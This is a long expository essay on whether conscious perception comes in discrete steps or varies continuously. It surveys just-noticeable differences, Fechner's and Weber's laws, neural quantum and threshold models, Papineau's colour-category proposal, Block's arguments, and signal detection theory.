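# Is Conscious Perception Discrete or Granular? The Evidence and What It Means for Artificial Subjects

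## What it would mean for experience to be granular

Conscious perception usually seems smooth. A sheet of red card in even light looks red all over, without dots or seams. A violin note swells from soft to loud without passing through steps, and a thrown ball crosses the air without jumps. Philosophers, psychologists and neuroscientists have long disputed whether experience really is smooth. On a discrete or granular view, experience has smallest steps or separate moments that people don't notice. On a continuous view, there is always room for another brightness or instant between any two. In *Is perception discrete or continuous?*, VanRullen and Koch (2003) remarked that scientists had often considered discrete perception but never widely accepted it, even though the continuous view, while intuitive, left much laboratory data unexplained.

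Our experience of the card, the note and the ball could each be granular in more than one way. Suppose someone dyes the card redder by tiny amounts. The experienced red might follow every change, or it might stay the same for a while and then switch to the next available red. The card's surface might also be experienced as smallest possible patches, each a single colour. The note's loudness might rise in steps because only certain levels can be experienced. Or any level might be possible, but the listener might hear the note in a limited number of separate episodes each second, each a little louder than the one before. The ball could appear to jump because only a limited number of positions can be experienced, or because experience updates only at intervals.

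### Grain in quality, time and space

Quality grain would be the smallest step between neighbouring values of an experienced quality such as brightness or pitch. Temporal grain would be the shortest separate unit in which experience occurs or renews itself. Spatial grain would be the smallest region of the visual field, or of the felt surface of the body, that can differ in quality from the region next to it.

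None of these kinds of grain implies another. A shadow puppet, for example, has roughly two brightnesses, lit and dark, but its outline can move smoothly to any position at any time, so it has grain only in quality. A wall of lamps on dimmer switches has grain in space, because nothing on it is smaller than a lamp, but each lamp can brighten continuously. A reel of film has grain in time, however fine the picture in each frame. So proof that vision updates ten times a second would not settle whether the experience of red varies in steps.

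Grain in time and grain in space are easiest to confuse in the case of the moving ball, because either would make the ball appear to hop. But only grain in time would make the length of the hop depend on the ball's speed. If experience renewed itself every tenth of a second, a ball moving at ten metres a second would advance one metre between updates, and a ball moving at one metre a second would advance ten centimetres. If experience were granular in space but not in time, the hops would be the same length at every speed, and a faster ball would only hop more often.

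Temporal grain is also compatible with quite different accounts of what happens between one unit and the next. Herzog, Kammer and Scharnowski (2016) defend discrete percepts in *Time Slices*, but they do not decide whether each percept lasts until the next one arrives or only for an instant, with no perception in between. They also do not think that the units must be equal in length or arrive at regular intervals.

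### Telling apart, processing and experiencing

The claim that "perception is discrete" can be about what an observer can tell apart, what the observer's brain does, or what the observer experiences. Experimenters can measure discrimination directly and record brain activity, but they have to infer experience from these measurements and from what people report.

A person's ability to tell two stimuli apart is an unreliable guide to whether they experience them differently. The philosopher Ned Block gives the example of two guitar strings tuned very slightly differently. Heard one at a time, they may sound exactly alike. Sounded together, they produce "beats", a throb in loudness whose rate equals the difference between the two frequencies, so strings at 440 and 441 cycles a second throb once a second. The listener can now tell that the pitches differ, though neither string sounds any different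 on its own. Similarly, a border can appear where two colour samples touch and vanish when someone slides them apart. Failing to tell two stimuli apart does not show that they are experienced alike either, because a judgement of "same" draws on cognition as well as perception. Block allows that two conscious percepts might differ without the person having cognitive access to the difference. The number of pitches a person can distinguish also differs from the number they can identify. People with absolute pitch can identify perhaps a hundred pitches but tell many thousands apart.

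Everyone agrees that brain processing is discrete in at least one sense, because a nerve cell either fires an impulse or does not. It is also continuous in other senses, since the voltage across the cell's membrane varies smoothly between impulses. Units are therefore easy to find in the brain, and the dispute is about whether any of them carry over into experience. Discrete percepts could also arise from nearly continuous unconscious processing, as Herzog and colleagues propose.

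Philosophers distinguish the vehicle of a representation, which is the state that does the representing, from its content, which is what that state represents. Either can be discrete when the other is continuous. A cinema film is a series of still frames, typically 24 per second, but it can depict a ball in smooth flight. The groove of a vinyl record is an unbroken wavy line, but the music recorded in it may be a piano scale, which rises in steps.

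Film is a limited model of the mind. A film's motion looks smooth because a viewer's visual system joins the frames, and there is no such viewer inside the brain. But the example still shows that smooth content is no evidence that the vehicle carrying it is smooth. If a person's experience came in separate episodes, each episode could still present a ball as moving.

Time may be a special case, however. Hoerl (2026), in *Time Perception*, notes that an experience of something green is not itself green, so in general an experience need not have the properties it presents. But an experience of movement does take place in time, as the movement does. Some philosophers hold that the experience unfolds over the same interval as the movement, and others that it is a momentary state with a short stretch of time as its content. Vehicle and content differ in their timing as freely as they do in the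 cinema only on the second kind of view.

### The just-noticeable difference

Most of the evidence on quality grain comes from psychophysics, the measurement of how sensation and judgement depend on physical stimuli, which Gustav Fechner founded in 1860. Gepshtein (2010), in *Two psychologies of perception and the prospect of their synthesis*, finds that Fechner's tradition rests on the assumption that the indivisible constituents of perception are just-noticeable differences. A rival tradition, from Franz Brentano to the Gestalt psychologists, took organised wholes as the indivisible units.

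The just-noticeable difference, or JND, is the difference between two stimuli that an observer detects at a fixed rate above chance. Suppose an observer sees two grey patches side by side on several hundred trials and has to pick the brighter one each time. One patch always has a luminance of 100 units. The observer picks correctly on 63% of trials when the other patch has a luminance of 101, 75% when it has 102, and 91% when it has 104. Guessing would give 50%. (The numbers are invented, but the pattern is typical.) The curve through these points is the psychometric function, which relates the size of a stimulus or difference to the share of trials on which the observer detects it. If the experimenter sets the criterion at 75% correct, the JND is 2 units.

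The curve has no special feature at 2 units. With a criterion of 90%, the same observer and the same curve would give a JND of about 3.8. A difference of 1 unit, half the original JND, already lifts performance well above guessing. The JND is a point that an experimenter chooses on a rising curve, and treating it as a smallest step of experience requires a further argument.

Weber's law, after the German physiologist Ernst Weber, describes how the JND changes with the stimulus. It grows in proportion to the starting intensity:

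ΔI = k × I

Here I is the starting intensity, ΔI is the JND, and k is a constant for the quality and the task. In the example, k is 2 divided by 100, or 0.02, so the JND is 1 unit for a patch of 50 units and 4 units for a patch of 200. The law holds fairly well over the middle range of many senses but breaks down for very faint stimuli. Block gives a JND of about 2% for visual contrast at the levels used in the experiments he discusses.

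The law implies that going from 100 units to 200 takes 35 JNDs, with each step adding 2% to the current level. This count describes how well an observer performs in a task. It doesn't show that the observer can experience only about 35 brightnesses in that range, because a continuous scale of brightness combined with some unsteadiness in the observer's nervous system could produce the same count.

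### The pink ice cube

Experience seems most clearly to lack grain in simple qualities such as color. In 1962 the American philosopher Wilfrid Sellars gave the example of a pink ice cube, which seems pink in every part, however small. Physics describes the cube as a crowd of molecules, none of which is pink. Sellars saw this as part of a larger conflict between the "manifest image" of persons who perceive and think and the "scientific image" of something like atoms in the void, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Wilfrid Sellars* entry explains. Moving the pink from the cube to the perceiver does not obviously help, since the brain also consists of small separate parts. In *Being No One* (2003), the German philosopher Thomas Metzinger called this feature ultrasmoothness, the apparent lack of any internal structure, gap or step in a simple experienced quality. His wider theory suggests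 where it might come from. He writes in *Precis of Being No One* that the instruments of representation cannot themselves be represented as such. For the ice cube, this would mean that the person never experiences the fine structure of the brain activity behind the pink, so the pink seems to have no structure.

Ultrasmoothness concerns how even a single patch of colour looks, while quality grain concerns the size of the steps between shades. A person with only forty possible experiences of red could still see each one as perfectly even, so discovering quality grain would not by itself show that ultrasmoothness is an illusion. This distinction is relevant to the argument that an artificial subject would have to represent qualities as perfectly smooth.

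Introspection may be poor at distinguishing an experience that leaves gaps out from an experience of gaplessness, so it is unclear how much weight the apparent continuity of experience deserves. But replying that experience has hidden parts raises a problem that Roelofs (2020) describes in a related debate. Some panpsychists, who hold that consciousness is a basic feature of matter, say that human experience consists of countless tiny experiences, and critics object that it does not seem that way. If the panpsychists answer that things are not always what they seem, physicalists can use the same answer to explain why consciousness seems to be more than a physical process. A defender of granular experience who relies on this answer therefore needs independent evidence that the parts exist.

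### Moments, streams and drops

Discrete views of experience are much older than psychophysics. Abhidharma, a body of Buddhist scholastic thought, divided conscious experience into brief events called dharmas. Herzog and colleagues place its theory of perception in the third century BCE, while the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mind in Indian Buddhist Philosophy* entry dates the Abhidharma traditions from roughly 150 BCE to 450 CE. The Buddha's discourses had already described experience as a succession of processes that arise and cease. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia's *Abhidharma* entry, the scholastics shortened the time scale of these processes to single moments. In the Theravāda version, each moment of consciousness lasts an instant, has exactly one object, and ends before the next begins, and there are eighty-nine basic types of these moments. These claims came from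 doctrine and meditation rather than measurement. Chadha's *Time-series of ephemeral impressions* examines the problem that momentariness creates for a Buddhist account of conscious experience.

The nineteenth-century biologist Karl Ernst von Baer used the word "moment" for the border between past and future. He also thought that an animal's inner life can run faster or slower over the same stretch of clock time, and that each creature measures nature by its own pace. Jakob von Uexküll, a later biologist, gave the moment a definition closer to an experiment. *Time-plans of the organisms* reports that he defined it as the length of time within which a creature can notice no movement, and that this length differs between species. In the 1950s the psychologist John Stroud turned the moment into a hypothesis about human perception in general.

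William James took both sides of the question. In *The Principles of Psychology* (1890), he described consciousness as a stream and argued against treating it as a string of separate sensations. He warned that a succession of feelings does not add up to a feeling of succession. But in the posthumous *Some Problems of Philosophy* (1911), he wrote that acquaintance with reality grows by "buds or drops of perception". He based this on the threshold of perception. A person perceives either nothing or a noticeable amount, so the drops "come totally or not at all".

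James saw the obvious objection. If a drop has no duration, no number of drops will add up to a stretch of time. If it has some duration, it can be divided into an earlier and a later half, and those halves can be divided again, so the drop is not a smallest unit. He answered that people can divide anything when they reflect on it later, but they live through the drop as a whole. He also did not think the units were sealed off from each other. In a passage reprinted in *Introduction to William James*, he says that the pulses of experience run into one another and seem to interpenetrate. His account is weaker in taking for granted that a threshold in what people notice shows how experience is composed.

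Much of the later argument is about whether that step is justified. When an observer cannot tell two reds apart, experience may have no shade between them, or noise in the nervous system may have obscured a difference that was there. The two reds may even produce different experiences that the observer is unable to compare. For time, the dispute is about whether the brain's rhythms divide perception into separate frames or only make it alternately better and worse, and whether any discrete processing makes experience discrete as well. Researchers do not divide into two camps on these questions. Herzog and colleagues firmly believe in discrete percepts, but they hold that periodic variation in reaction times, long a favourite argument for discreteness, may reflect rhythms in unconscious processing and reveal nothing about conscious perception.

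## The view that sensed qualities come in steps

### Fechner's unit of sensation

The search for steps in sensed qualities began with Fechner's attempt to measure sensation. Sensations can't be held against a standard the way lengths can, so Fechner counted just-noticeable differences (JNDs). He put the zero of sensation at the faintest stimulus a person can detect and assumed that every JND above that point adds the same amount of sensation, however strong the stimulus already is.

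Combined with Weber's law, this assumption gives a formula. If each JND multiplies the intensity by 1 + k, the number of JNDs between the faintest detectable intensity, I₀, and any higher intensity, I, is

n = log(I / I₀) / log(1 + k)

Sensation is proportional to n, so it grows with the logarithm of the intensity. Each doubling of intensity therefore adds the same amount of sensation. A grey patch that brightens from 200 units to 400 should seem to change as much as one that brightens from 100 to 200, although the first gains twice as much light.

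Dzhafarov and Colonius argue that Fechner wanted a mathematical theory of sensation magnitudes and measured discrimination to inform it. But his assumption does not follow from Weber's law, which leaves open how large a just-noticeable difference feels. The Harvard psychologist S. S. Stevens asked listeners to assign numbers to the loudness of tones, found that the numbers did not follow a logarithm, and attacked Fechner's theory in 1960 and 1961.

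Even if all JNDs feel equal, they may only be convenient units of measurement. A plank measured in centimetres need not be a whole number of centimetres long. Fechner himself used calculus to derive his law, treating sensation as growing smoothly.

### The neural quantum

The clearest version of the idea that the steps are real is a theory of hearing. The physicist Georg von Békésy first argued for it, and Stephen Link recounts that Stevens, Clifford Morgan and John Volkmann adopted it wholesale. The three published their version in 1941, proposing that a sensory system responds to stimulation only in whole units, which they called neural quanta.

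Suppose that 10 units of stimulation set off one quantum (the numbers are again invented). A steady background tone with a strength of 64 sets off six quanta and leaves 4 units over. These 4 units have no effect alone, but they count towards the next quantum, so strengthening the tone by 6 units sets off a seventh quantum, while strengthening it by only 5 does not.

The listener's sensitivity also drifts from moment to moment by much more than one quantum, so when the extra stimulation arrives, the leftover is equally likely to be anything from 0 up to 10. An increment of 3 completes another quantum only if the leftover is at least 7, which happens 30% of the time. If one extra quantum were enough for the listener to notice a change, detection would rise in a straight line from 0% with no increment to 100% with an increment of 10.

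But the drift in sensitivity also adds and removes quanta when nobody has touched the tone. Stevens and his colleagues supposed that listeners therefore ignore changes of one quantum and report only changes of two. An increment of 10 or less can never add two quanta. An increment of 13 adds two on 30% of occasions, an increment of 15 does so half the time, and an increment of 20 always does. If Q is the stimulation needed for one quantum and ΔI is the increment, the share of increments that the listener detects is

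P = (ΔI − Q) / Q, for ΔI between Q and 2Q

Detection should rise in a straight line, and the smallest increment a listener always notices should be exactly twice the largest one they never notice. This prediction is risky because the quantum theory uses a single number, Q, to fix both the position and the steepness of the line, while the usual S-shaped psychometric function needs a separate number for each. A less sensitive listener, whose line starts at a larger increment, must therefore also have a shallower line. The theory also implies that the JND is not itself the quality grain, since with a criterion of 75% detection the JND would be 1.75 quanta.

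In the 1941 experiments, a small number of practised listeners heard a steady tone. Every few seconds the experimenters briefly raised its intensity to test loudness, or its frequency to test pitch, and the listener pressed a key on noticing a change. All the increments in a run were the same size. The experimenters plotted each person's results separately, because averaging results from people with different quanta would turn their straight lines into an S-shaped curve. For both pitch and loudness, they reported points that lay close to straight lines, with roughly the predicted ratio of two to one.

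Others found it hard to get the same result. In 1944 George Miller and Wendell Garner mixed increments of different sizes in random order and obtained S-shaped curves. Several later experimenters, including John Corso, did not find the predicted lines. Defenders of the theory replied that the lines appear only if the listener attends steadily, the equipment adds almost no noise, and the increments are brief and of one size within a run, so that the listener has no reason to shift the standard for what counts as noticeable. A listener who sometimes waits for two quanta and sometimes for three produces a mixture of two lines, which looks much like an S. Stevens was still defending the theory on these grounds in 1972.

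The reply is reasonable, since noise would blur real steps, but it makes the theory difficult to refute, because a curved result can always be blamed on poor conditions. The shape of the curve is also weak evidence. An ordinary S-shaped curve can stay within about 5 percentage points of the predicted line along its whole length. With a hundred trials for each size of increment, chance alone typically moves a point near the middle of the curve by about the same amount. The two-to-one ratio is better evidence, since an S-shaped curve would produce it only by coincidence.

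Link accepts that the data, particularly those of Stevens, fit the straight line well, but he holds that the derivation of the line from the theory's assumptions is wrong. If he is right, a good fit does not confirm the theory, and the straight lines need some other explanation.

The theory also places the steps at only one stage of hearing. In Link's account, one part of the auditory system preserves the exact effect of a sound, and a later part registers only which criterion values the effect has exceeded. The leftover makes sense only if the system works this way, because some part of it has to retain the 4 units that have not yet triggered a quantum. To infer quality grain from neural quanta, a defender must also assume that the experience of loudness depends only on the later stage.

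Research on hearing still gives sensory quanta some support. Noticing that a tone has changed and telling which way it changed are different tasks with different thresholds. For small changes in a sound's frequency, intensity or rate of amplitude fluctuation, the standard model, which assumes bell-shaped noise of constant spread, does not predict the observed relation between the two thresholds. A model with sensory quanta does, but so does one in which a small change triggers a few discrete events whose number varies at random. In the second model, a given amount of stimulation need not add one step, so the result is evidence against the standard model of noise but not for a fixed grain.

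### Models with a few discrete states

In 1963 the mathematical psychologist R. Duncan Luce proposed a simpler model with only two mental states, "detection" and "no detection", separated by a fixed sensory threshold. Kellen, Erdfelder and colleagues (2016) count it among his most controversial contributions. Its popular rival, signal detection theory, allows infinitely many internal states. In that theory, each stimulus produces a noisy internal value, which the observer compares with a criterion.

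Older threshold models assumed a high threshold that background noise never crosses, so anyone who reports a tone when there was none must be guessing. Luce's threshold was low enough for noise to cross it occasionally. Suppose a faint tone puts a listener into the detection state on 70% of trials, and silence does so on 20%. A listener who says "yes" whenever in that state will correctly report 70% of the tones and give false alarms on 20% of the silent trials. A cautious listener, who says "yes" only half the time when in that state, will score 35% and 10%. An eager listener, who always says "yes" in that state and also says it on half of the other trials, will score 85% and 60%.

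On Luce's model, a graph of correct detections against false alarms should therefore be two straight lines that meet at a corner, here at 20% false alarms and 70% detections. A high-threshold model gives a single straight line, and signal detection theory normally gives a smooth curve.

*The psychophysics of visual search* describes the high threshold as largely discredited for simple detection and discrimination, although it persists in research on how people search a scene for a target. Luce's low threshold did better, partly because the corner it predicts in the data is hard to tell from a smooth curve when an experiment supplies only a few scattered points. Kellen and colleagues found that two states were enough to account for several important results, which challenged the common belief that the data require a continuous representation. In 1969 David Krantz examined where Luce's model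 worked and where it failed, and proposed adding a third state that very clear signals can produce but noise alone never does.

The success of Luce's model falls well short of showing that sensed qualities come in steps. Its two states determine only whether a listener detects a tone, and the loudness of a detected tone could still vary smoothly.

### A million colours or a hundred

The quantum theory puts the steps close to the size of a JND. The philosopher David Papineau argues for much larger steps in *Can We Really See a Million Colours?* (2015). People can tell apart well over a million colours when samples are shown side by side. Nearly all philosophers have concluded from this that people can have more than a million different colour experiences, but Papineau thinks this does not follow.

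The usual reasoning assumes that to see a difference between two adjacent samples, a person must first have a different colour response to each and then register that the responses differ. Papineau proposes that people can see the difference directly, without having two different responses to compare. He suggests that two processes jointly produce colour experience. A "surface classifier" puts each surface into one of a limited number of colour categories. A "difference detector" compares the light from neighbouring regions by subtracting one value from the other, and keeps only the result. It can therefore register that two samples differ even when the classifier has put both in the same category.

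He uses a hundred categories as an illustration and gives no real figure. The number depends on how the brain is organised, and he thinks it probably varies between people, from perhaps a few dozen to many hundreds in a painter or an interior decorator. With a hundred categories and a million distinguishable colours, the average category would cover about ten thousand colours. Colours differ in hue, brightness and saturation, so an average category would be roughly twenty JNDs wide in each dimension.

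If orange samples are arranged in a long row, each just noticeably different from the next, the proposal implies that looking at samples 23 and 24 together could be exactly like looking at samples 27 and 28 together. In both cases the viewer would see only two orange surfaces, one slightly redder than the other. On the usual view, the two pairs must look different because each of the four samples produces its own response.

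People are much worse at telling similar samples apart when they cannot see them side by side, and their performance drops quickly as the gap between the samples widens. In a 1955 experiment by Hamwi and Landis, which Papineau cites, most observers who saw the samples one after the other could reliably judge only a few dozen colours to be the same or different. Papineau suggests that people may never have experienced an exact shade, whereas the usual explanation is that they forget it. He does not claim that a few dozen is the true number of responses, and he accepts that memory may account for part of the loss.

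He also argues from the uses of colour vision. One is recognising things, such as a ripe cherry or a friend's dog. A hundred categories would be enough for that, and a million might get in the way, because cherries differ from one another and the same dog changes colour over time. Another use is finding the edges of objects. A shadow changes the intensity of the light from a surface but generally not its mix of wavelengths, so a change in wavelength is often a better sign of an edge than a change in intensity. Even the smallest detectable difference is useful here. Some cells in the primary visual cortex respond to differences in wavelength between neighbouring regions and discard the absolute values, so they can signal a boundary between two colours without identifying the colours.

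Brain injuries can impair either of the two abilities while sparing the other. People with cerebral achromatopsia, a loss of colour vision after brain damage, report that everything looks black, white and grey. Yet they can easily find a boundary between two surfaces that differ only in wavelength. Other patients still experience hues but cannot make out forms, and they see changes in the lighting as changes of colour. The contrast is less clear than these descriptions suggest, because many achromatopsic patients have lost only part of their colour vision and have other impairments.

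These findings support the claim that the brain detects colour differences and classifies colours by separate processes. They give much weaker support to the claim that the classifier has few outputs, because damage could remove one process and spare the other even if the classifier had a million outputs. The case for a small number rests mainly on the argument that finer categories would be useless, and on the poor performance with samples shown one after another. Papineau grants that neither introspection nor discrimination tests can easily establish how many outputs there are.

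Someone might object that people can simply see that each tiny part of a scene has its own exact colour. He replies that this treats vision like a printed picture, in which the colour of every dot fixes the look of the whole. Later stages of visual processing discard much local detail and pass on conclusions about edges, shapes and surfaces. He argues that if differences entered experience directly, things would seem to us just as they do now.

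He uses introspection to support his own view too. A picture of the colour spectrum looks to him like separate regions, such as orange, yellow and green, with fairly definite boundaries. But he says that people experience loudness, pitch, warmth and hardness as varying continuously. So even if his argument about colour is right, it does not follow that every sensed quality comes in steps. He also thinks his view removes a puzzle about chains of colour samples in which each sample matches the next but the first and last visibly differ.

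### Telling pitches apart and naming them

The gap between discrimination and identification is at least as wide for pitch as for colour. *Physical Measurements of Audition and Their Bearing on the Theory of Hearing* (1923) estimated that a normal ear can distinguish about 300,000 pure tones, counting differences in both pitch and intensity. People with absolute pitch, who can identify perhaps a hundred pitches, are no better than other musically literate people at telling two pitches apart. Block takes seriously the possibility that people overestimate how many pitch experiences they have. Each of the thousands of pitches seems to have its own character, but this impression may come from hearing the differences between notes rather than each note by itself.

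In *The Magical Number Seven, Plus or Minus Two* (1956), George Miller reviewed experiments in which listeners without special training could reliably identify only about six pitches. Spreading the tones over a range about twenty times wider hardly changed that number. If the limit came from a limited stock of pitch experiences, the wider range should have contained more of them, and listeners should have been able to identify more pitches. The limit therefore probably comes from memory or judgement, which makes it poor evidence of large steps in how pitch sounds.

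Block also gives the best argument against using difference detectors to explain all fine discrimination. He accepts that some differences are visible only through a special cue. For example, two trees of almost equal height may look the same until one sees how far each sticks up above the forest canopy. But such cues are easily lost, and the canopy no longer helps from another angle. If all fine discrimination depended on such cues, it should fail whenever the situation changed.

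Observers can still make some fine comparisons despite such changes. Attention can raise a patch's apparent contrast by about 6%, three times the just-noticeable difference. It has similar effects on colour, speed, size, flicker rate and several other magnitudes, and it seems unlikely that a special detector produces the effect for each one. Observers can even compare a patch they see now with one they remember, even if the remembered patch was in another part of the visual field. Block concludes that these comparisons probably depend on the individual percepts, so the percepts themselves must differ.

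The argument is evidence against very large steps in contrast, but it does not rule out smaller ones. The shifts are bigger than a JND, so a scale with steps of 3% or 4% could still register them. The argument is also weaker against Papineau's claim about colour, because the experiments with remembered patches tested contrast, and his claim does not require every quality to work as colour does.

Block points out, however, that a percept can be very imprecise and still differ slightly from its neighbours. One percept might represent a contrast of anywhere between 4% and 98%, and another anywhere between 4.1% and 98.1%. The same could be true of pitch. If each experienced pitch covered a broad range that overlapped with the next, a listener might be able to name only a few notes, even though the ranges shifted smoothly as the note rose.

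## The view that sensed qualities vary continuously and thresholds come from noise

If experienced pitch and brightness vary smoothly rather than in steps, the usual explanation for why people miss small differences is noise. The same stimulus affects an observer slightly differently each time, so the brighter of two similar patches sometimes has the weaker effect, and the observer picks the wrong one as the brighter.

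### Noisy values and a criterion

Signal detection theory gives this explanation a mathematical form. Wilson Tanner and John Swets first applied it to perception in 1954. Landy's *Signal Detection Theory* introduces it with the example of someone on a foggy night deciding whether another person is approaching. The brain combines faint footsteps, a blurred outline and a trace of perfume into a single number, the strength of the evidence. This number is higher on average when someone is there, but it varies from one occasion to the next. Some of the variation comes from outside the observer. For example, the number of photons that reach the eye from a dim spot varies randomly. The rest comes from the observer's nerve cells, which respond differently to identical stimuli.

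In the standard version, a signal and its absence each produce a bell-shaped (normal) distribution of internal values, and both distributions have the same width. The observer says "yes" whenever the value exceeds a criterion. Sensitivity, or d', is the distance between the two distributions in units of their standard deviation:

d' = (μS − μN) / σ

Here μS is the average internal value when there is a signal, μN is the average when there is none, and σ is the standard deviation.

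Landy gives an example with 60 signal trials and 60 trials without a signal. The observer says "yes" on 47 of the signal trials, a hit rate of 78%, and on 21 of the others, a false-alarm rate of 35%. In a normal distribution, these rates correspond to points 0.78 standard deviations above the mean and 0.39 below it. The distance between those points, 1.17, is d'. A stricter observer with the same senses would have fewer hits and fewer false alarms but the same d'.

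On this account, even a very faint tone shifts the distribution of internal values up a little, because no barrier blocks weak stimuli. The listener misses the tone when the value on that trial happens to fall below the criterion, which the listener could have set higher or lower.

### Half a just-noticeable difference

When an observer has to choose the brighter of two patches, each patch produces an internal value and the observer picks the larger. The difference between the two values varies more than either value alone, by a factor of √2, because both are noisy. This gives

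proportion correct = Φ(d'/√2)

where Φ(x) is the share of a normal distribution that lies below a point x standard deviations above its mean.

An observer needs a d' of about 0.95 to score 75%. If the experimenter sets the just-noticeable difference (JND) at 75% correct, and d' grows in proportion to the difference between the patches, the observer will score about 63% at half a JND, where d' is 0.48, and about 57% at a quarter of a JND. A score of 57% is only slightly better than guessing, but over a thousand trials that advantage would be more than four times the typical error due to chance.

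The formula gives a smooth curve, and setting the threshold at 75% correct is only a convention. Landy gives a d' of 1, which corresponds to 76% correct, as another possible threshold.

The figures for half and a quarter of a JND depend on d' growing in proportion to the difference. In *Physiological Implications of Psychophysical Data*, Tanner (1961) reported that in visual detection d' grew with at least the square of the added intensity. If d' grew with the square, half a JND would give only 57% and a quarter would give 52%. Tanner suspected that observers were unsure when and where a faint signal would appear. In a hearing experiment, he removed most of this uncertainty by adding the signal to a loud tone that matched it in pitch and timing, and the relationship became linear. So proportional growth is a better assumption for comparing two clearly visible patches than for detecting a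 very faint one.

Weber's law does not require steps either. In the earlier grey-patch example, a JND of 2 units at a luminance of 100 implies noise with a standard deviation of about 2.1 units. If the noise doubles when the luminance doubles, so does the JND. Constant noise on an internal scale that compresses high intensities would have the same effect, and Landy notes that many other combinations of scale and noise fit the law.

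### Steps hidden by noise

Suppose instead that brightness does come in steps, each one JND wide, and that there is no noise. The observer would have to guess when two patches were on the same step, because they would look the same, and would always see the difference when they were on different steps. The score for any single pair would therefore be either 50% or 100%, and could not be 63%.

An experimenter could still get intermediate scores by pooling results across different pairs. Among pairs half a step apart, half have a boundary between them, so their average score would be 75%. To find the steps, the experimenter would have to test the same pair many times.

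Noise can hide the steps even then. Suppose the effect of each patch varies a little before the visual system rounds it to the nearest step, and the observer guesses when both patches round to the same step. The last column of the table gives the scores when this variation has a standard deviation of 0.96 steps.

| Difference between patches | Smooth scale with noise | Steps without noise | Steps with noise |
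|---|---|---|---|
| a quarter of a JND | 57% | 50% or 100% | 57% |
| half a JND | 63% | 50% or 100% | 63% |
| one JND | 75% | 100% | 75% |
| two JNDs | 91% | 100% | 91% |

The two noisy observers have the same scores because noise sometimes pushes a patch across a boundary, and does so more often when the patch is closer to it. The share of trials on which this happens therefore depends on the patch's exact position within the step.

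Steps can be detected when they are wide compared with the noise. If the noise were only a fifth of a step, an observer comparing two patches half a step apart would score 89% if a boundary lay between them and 60% if not. But the JND is about as large as one standard deviation of the noise, so steps of about one JND or less would go undetected. Steps could also be detected if all the noise came after the rounding, because the observer would then score 50% on two patches on the same step, however often they were compared.

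The psychometric function therefore cannot show whether brightness has a fine quality grain. Tanner noted that infinitely many models fit any finite set of data equally well, and that later data can rule out a model but never confirm it. Signal detection theory does not require a continuous internal scale, and Landy also applies it to counts of photons or nerve impulses, which are whole numbers.

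### Graded values against two states

Other measurements can at least distinguish many graded internal values from a single threshold. One is the receiver operating characteristic (ROC), the graph of hits against false alarms on which Luce's model predicts a corner. An observer with a d' of 1 might have 39% hits and 10% false alarms when cautious, and 84% hits and 50% false alarms when less cautious.

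According to high-threshold theory, every false alarm is a guess, so an experimenter can calculate the true detection rate by subtracting the false-alarm rate from the hit rate and dividing the result by one minus the false-alarm rate. This observer's true detection rate would then be 32% in the cautious condition and 68% in the other, even though the stimulus and the observer's eyes were the same in both.

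This problem appeared in an experiment with mice near the faintest light they could see. According to *Signal Detection Theoretic Estimates of the Murine Absolute Visual Threshold*, the high-threshold estimate depended on how willing a mouse was to respond, while the estimate from signal detection theory did not. Hit and false-alarm rates also drifted during 400-trial sessions, and signal detection theory accounted for this drift. In four sessions from two of the mice, d' was 0.47 and 0.76 with the dimmer light, and 1.12 and 1.24 with the brighter one.

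Confidence ratings give an ROC more quickly. Landy describes a five-point scale from certain that a signal is absent to certain that it is present. The experimenter first counts only the highest rating as "yes", then the highest two, and so on, which gives four pairs of hit and false-alarm rates from one session. A smooth curve through these points suggests that the observer has access to graded evidence.

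But an observer with only two internal states could produce nearly the same curve. Take the listener from Luce's model who enters the detection state on 70% of trials with a tone and 20% of silent ones. Suppose this listener gives ratings of 5, 4, 3 and 2 on 50%, 30%, 15% and 5% of trials in the detection state, and ratings of 4, 3, 2 and 1 on 10%, 20%, 30% and 40% of trials in the other state. Counting ratings of at least 5, 4, 3 and 2 in turn as "yes" gives hit rates of 35%, 59%, 76% and 88%, with false-alarm rates of 10%, 24%, 43% and 68%. All four points are within about 3 percentage points of the smooth curve for a d' of 0.87. Ratings are therefore good evidence for graded values only if people do not vary their ratings within a single state in this way.

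Second choices are a more direct test. An observer looks for a faint target in one of four places and names the most likely place, then the next most likely. On high-threshold theory, a wrong first choice means the observer detected nothing, so the second choice is a guess among the three remaining places and should be right 33% of the time. On signal detection theory, when the first choice is wrong, the target often has the second-highest internal value. With a d' of 1, the first choice should be right 55% of the time, and the second choice should also be right in 55% of the trials where the first was wrong.

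In 1961 Swets, Tanner and Theodore Birdsall found that second choices were correct more often than chance, but less often than the simplest version of signal detection theory predicts. They proposed that stronger signals are also noisier, with the standard deviation rising a quarter as much as the average.

Solomon (2007), in *Contrast discrimination*, repeated the test with four striped patches flashed for 0.18 seconds. When three of the four places were blank, two observers showed a rise in noise of 0.26 to 0.28, close to the 0.25 found in 1961. The second choices of the third observer, Solomon himself, fitted a high threshold over 1,800 trials. He suggests that he may have been choosing more or less at random. He also mentions a 1963 experiment on light detection in which only one of three observers did better than chance.

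Solomon then made all four patches clearly visible and gave one of them more contrast. This version is more relevant to quality grain because it tests how people compare stimuli they already see. Second choices were generally more accurate than in the detection task, and the four observers' results implied a rise in noise of only 0.09 to 0.21. He concludes that the results rule out a high threshold for comparing contrasts but not a low threshold like Luce's, because some correct second choices could have been lucky guesses.

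Evidence from second choices also counts against the idea of a threshold for touch. Perez, Donoso and Medina (2010), in *A critical experimental study of the classical tactile threshold theory*, tested vibrations below the traditional threshold. People's second choices were still better than chance, which should not happen if the vibrations had no effect on their senses.

The clearest exception is *Second choices in a visual span of apprehension task* (Yellott and Curnow, 1967), which used a different kind of task to measure how much four observers could take in from a brief visual display. After an error, the observers' second choices were no better than chance. This may mean that observers either recognise a symbol in such a display or miss it altogether. Recognition could be all-or-none even if the symbol's brightness varied smoothly.

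Together, these experiments make a high threshold unlikely for simple sensory comparisons. They don't distinguish a continuous scale from one with many small steps, because an observer's second choice can beat chance whenever there are enough steps to rank the alternatives.

### Noise in experience or in access to it

Signal detection theory describes the process between a stimulus and a response, and experience could arise at any point in that process. In the grey-patch example, all the noise might arise before experience. A patch of 100 units would then look as bright as a patch of 98 on one trial and as bright as a patch of 102 on another. An observer who picked the wrong patch would correctly report that it looked brighter. Alternatively, all the noise might arise after experience, in the observer's access to it. The brighter patch would then look brighter every time, but the observer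 would sometimes misjudge how it looked.

The scores would be the same in both cases. They would also be the same if each stage added independent noise with a standard deviation of about 1.5 units, since the two sources would combine to about 2.1. Because d' depends on the total noise, it can't be used to determine where the noise arises.

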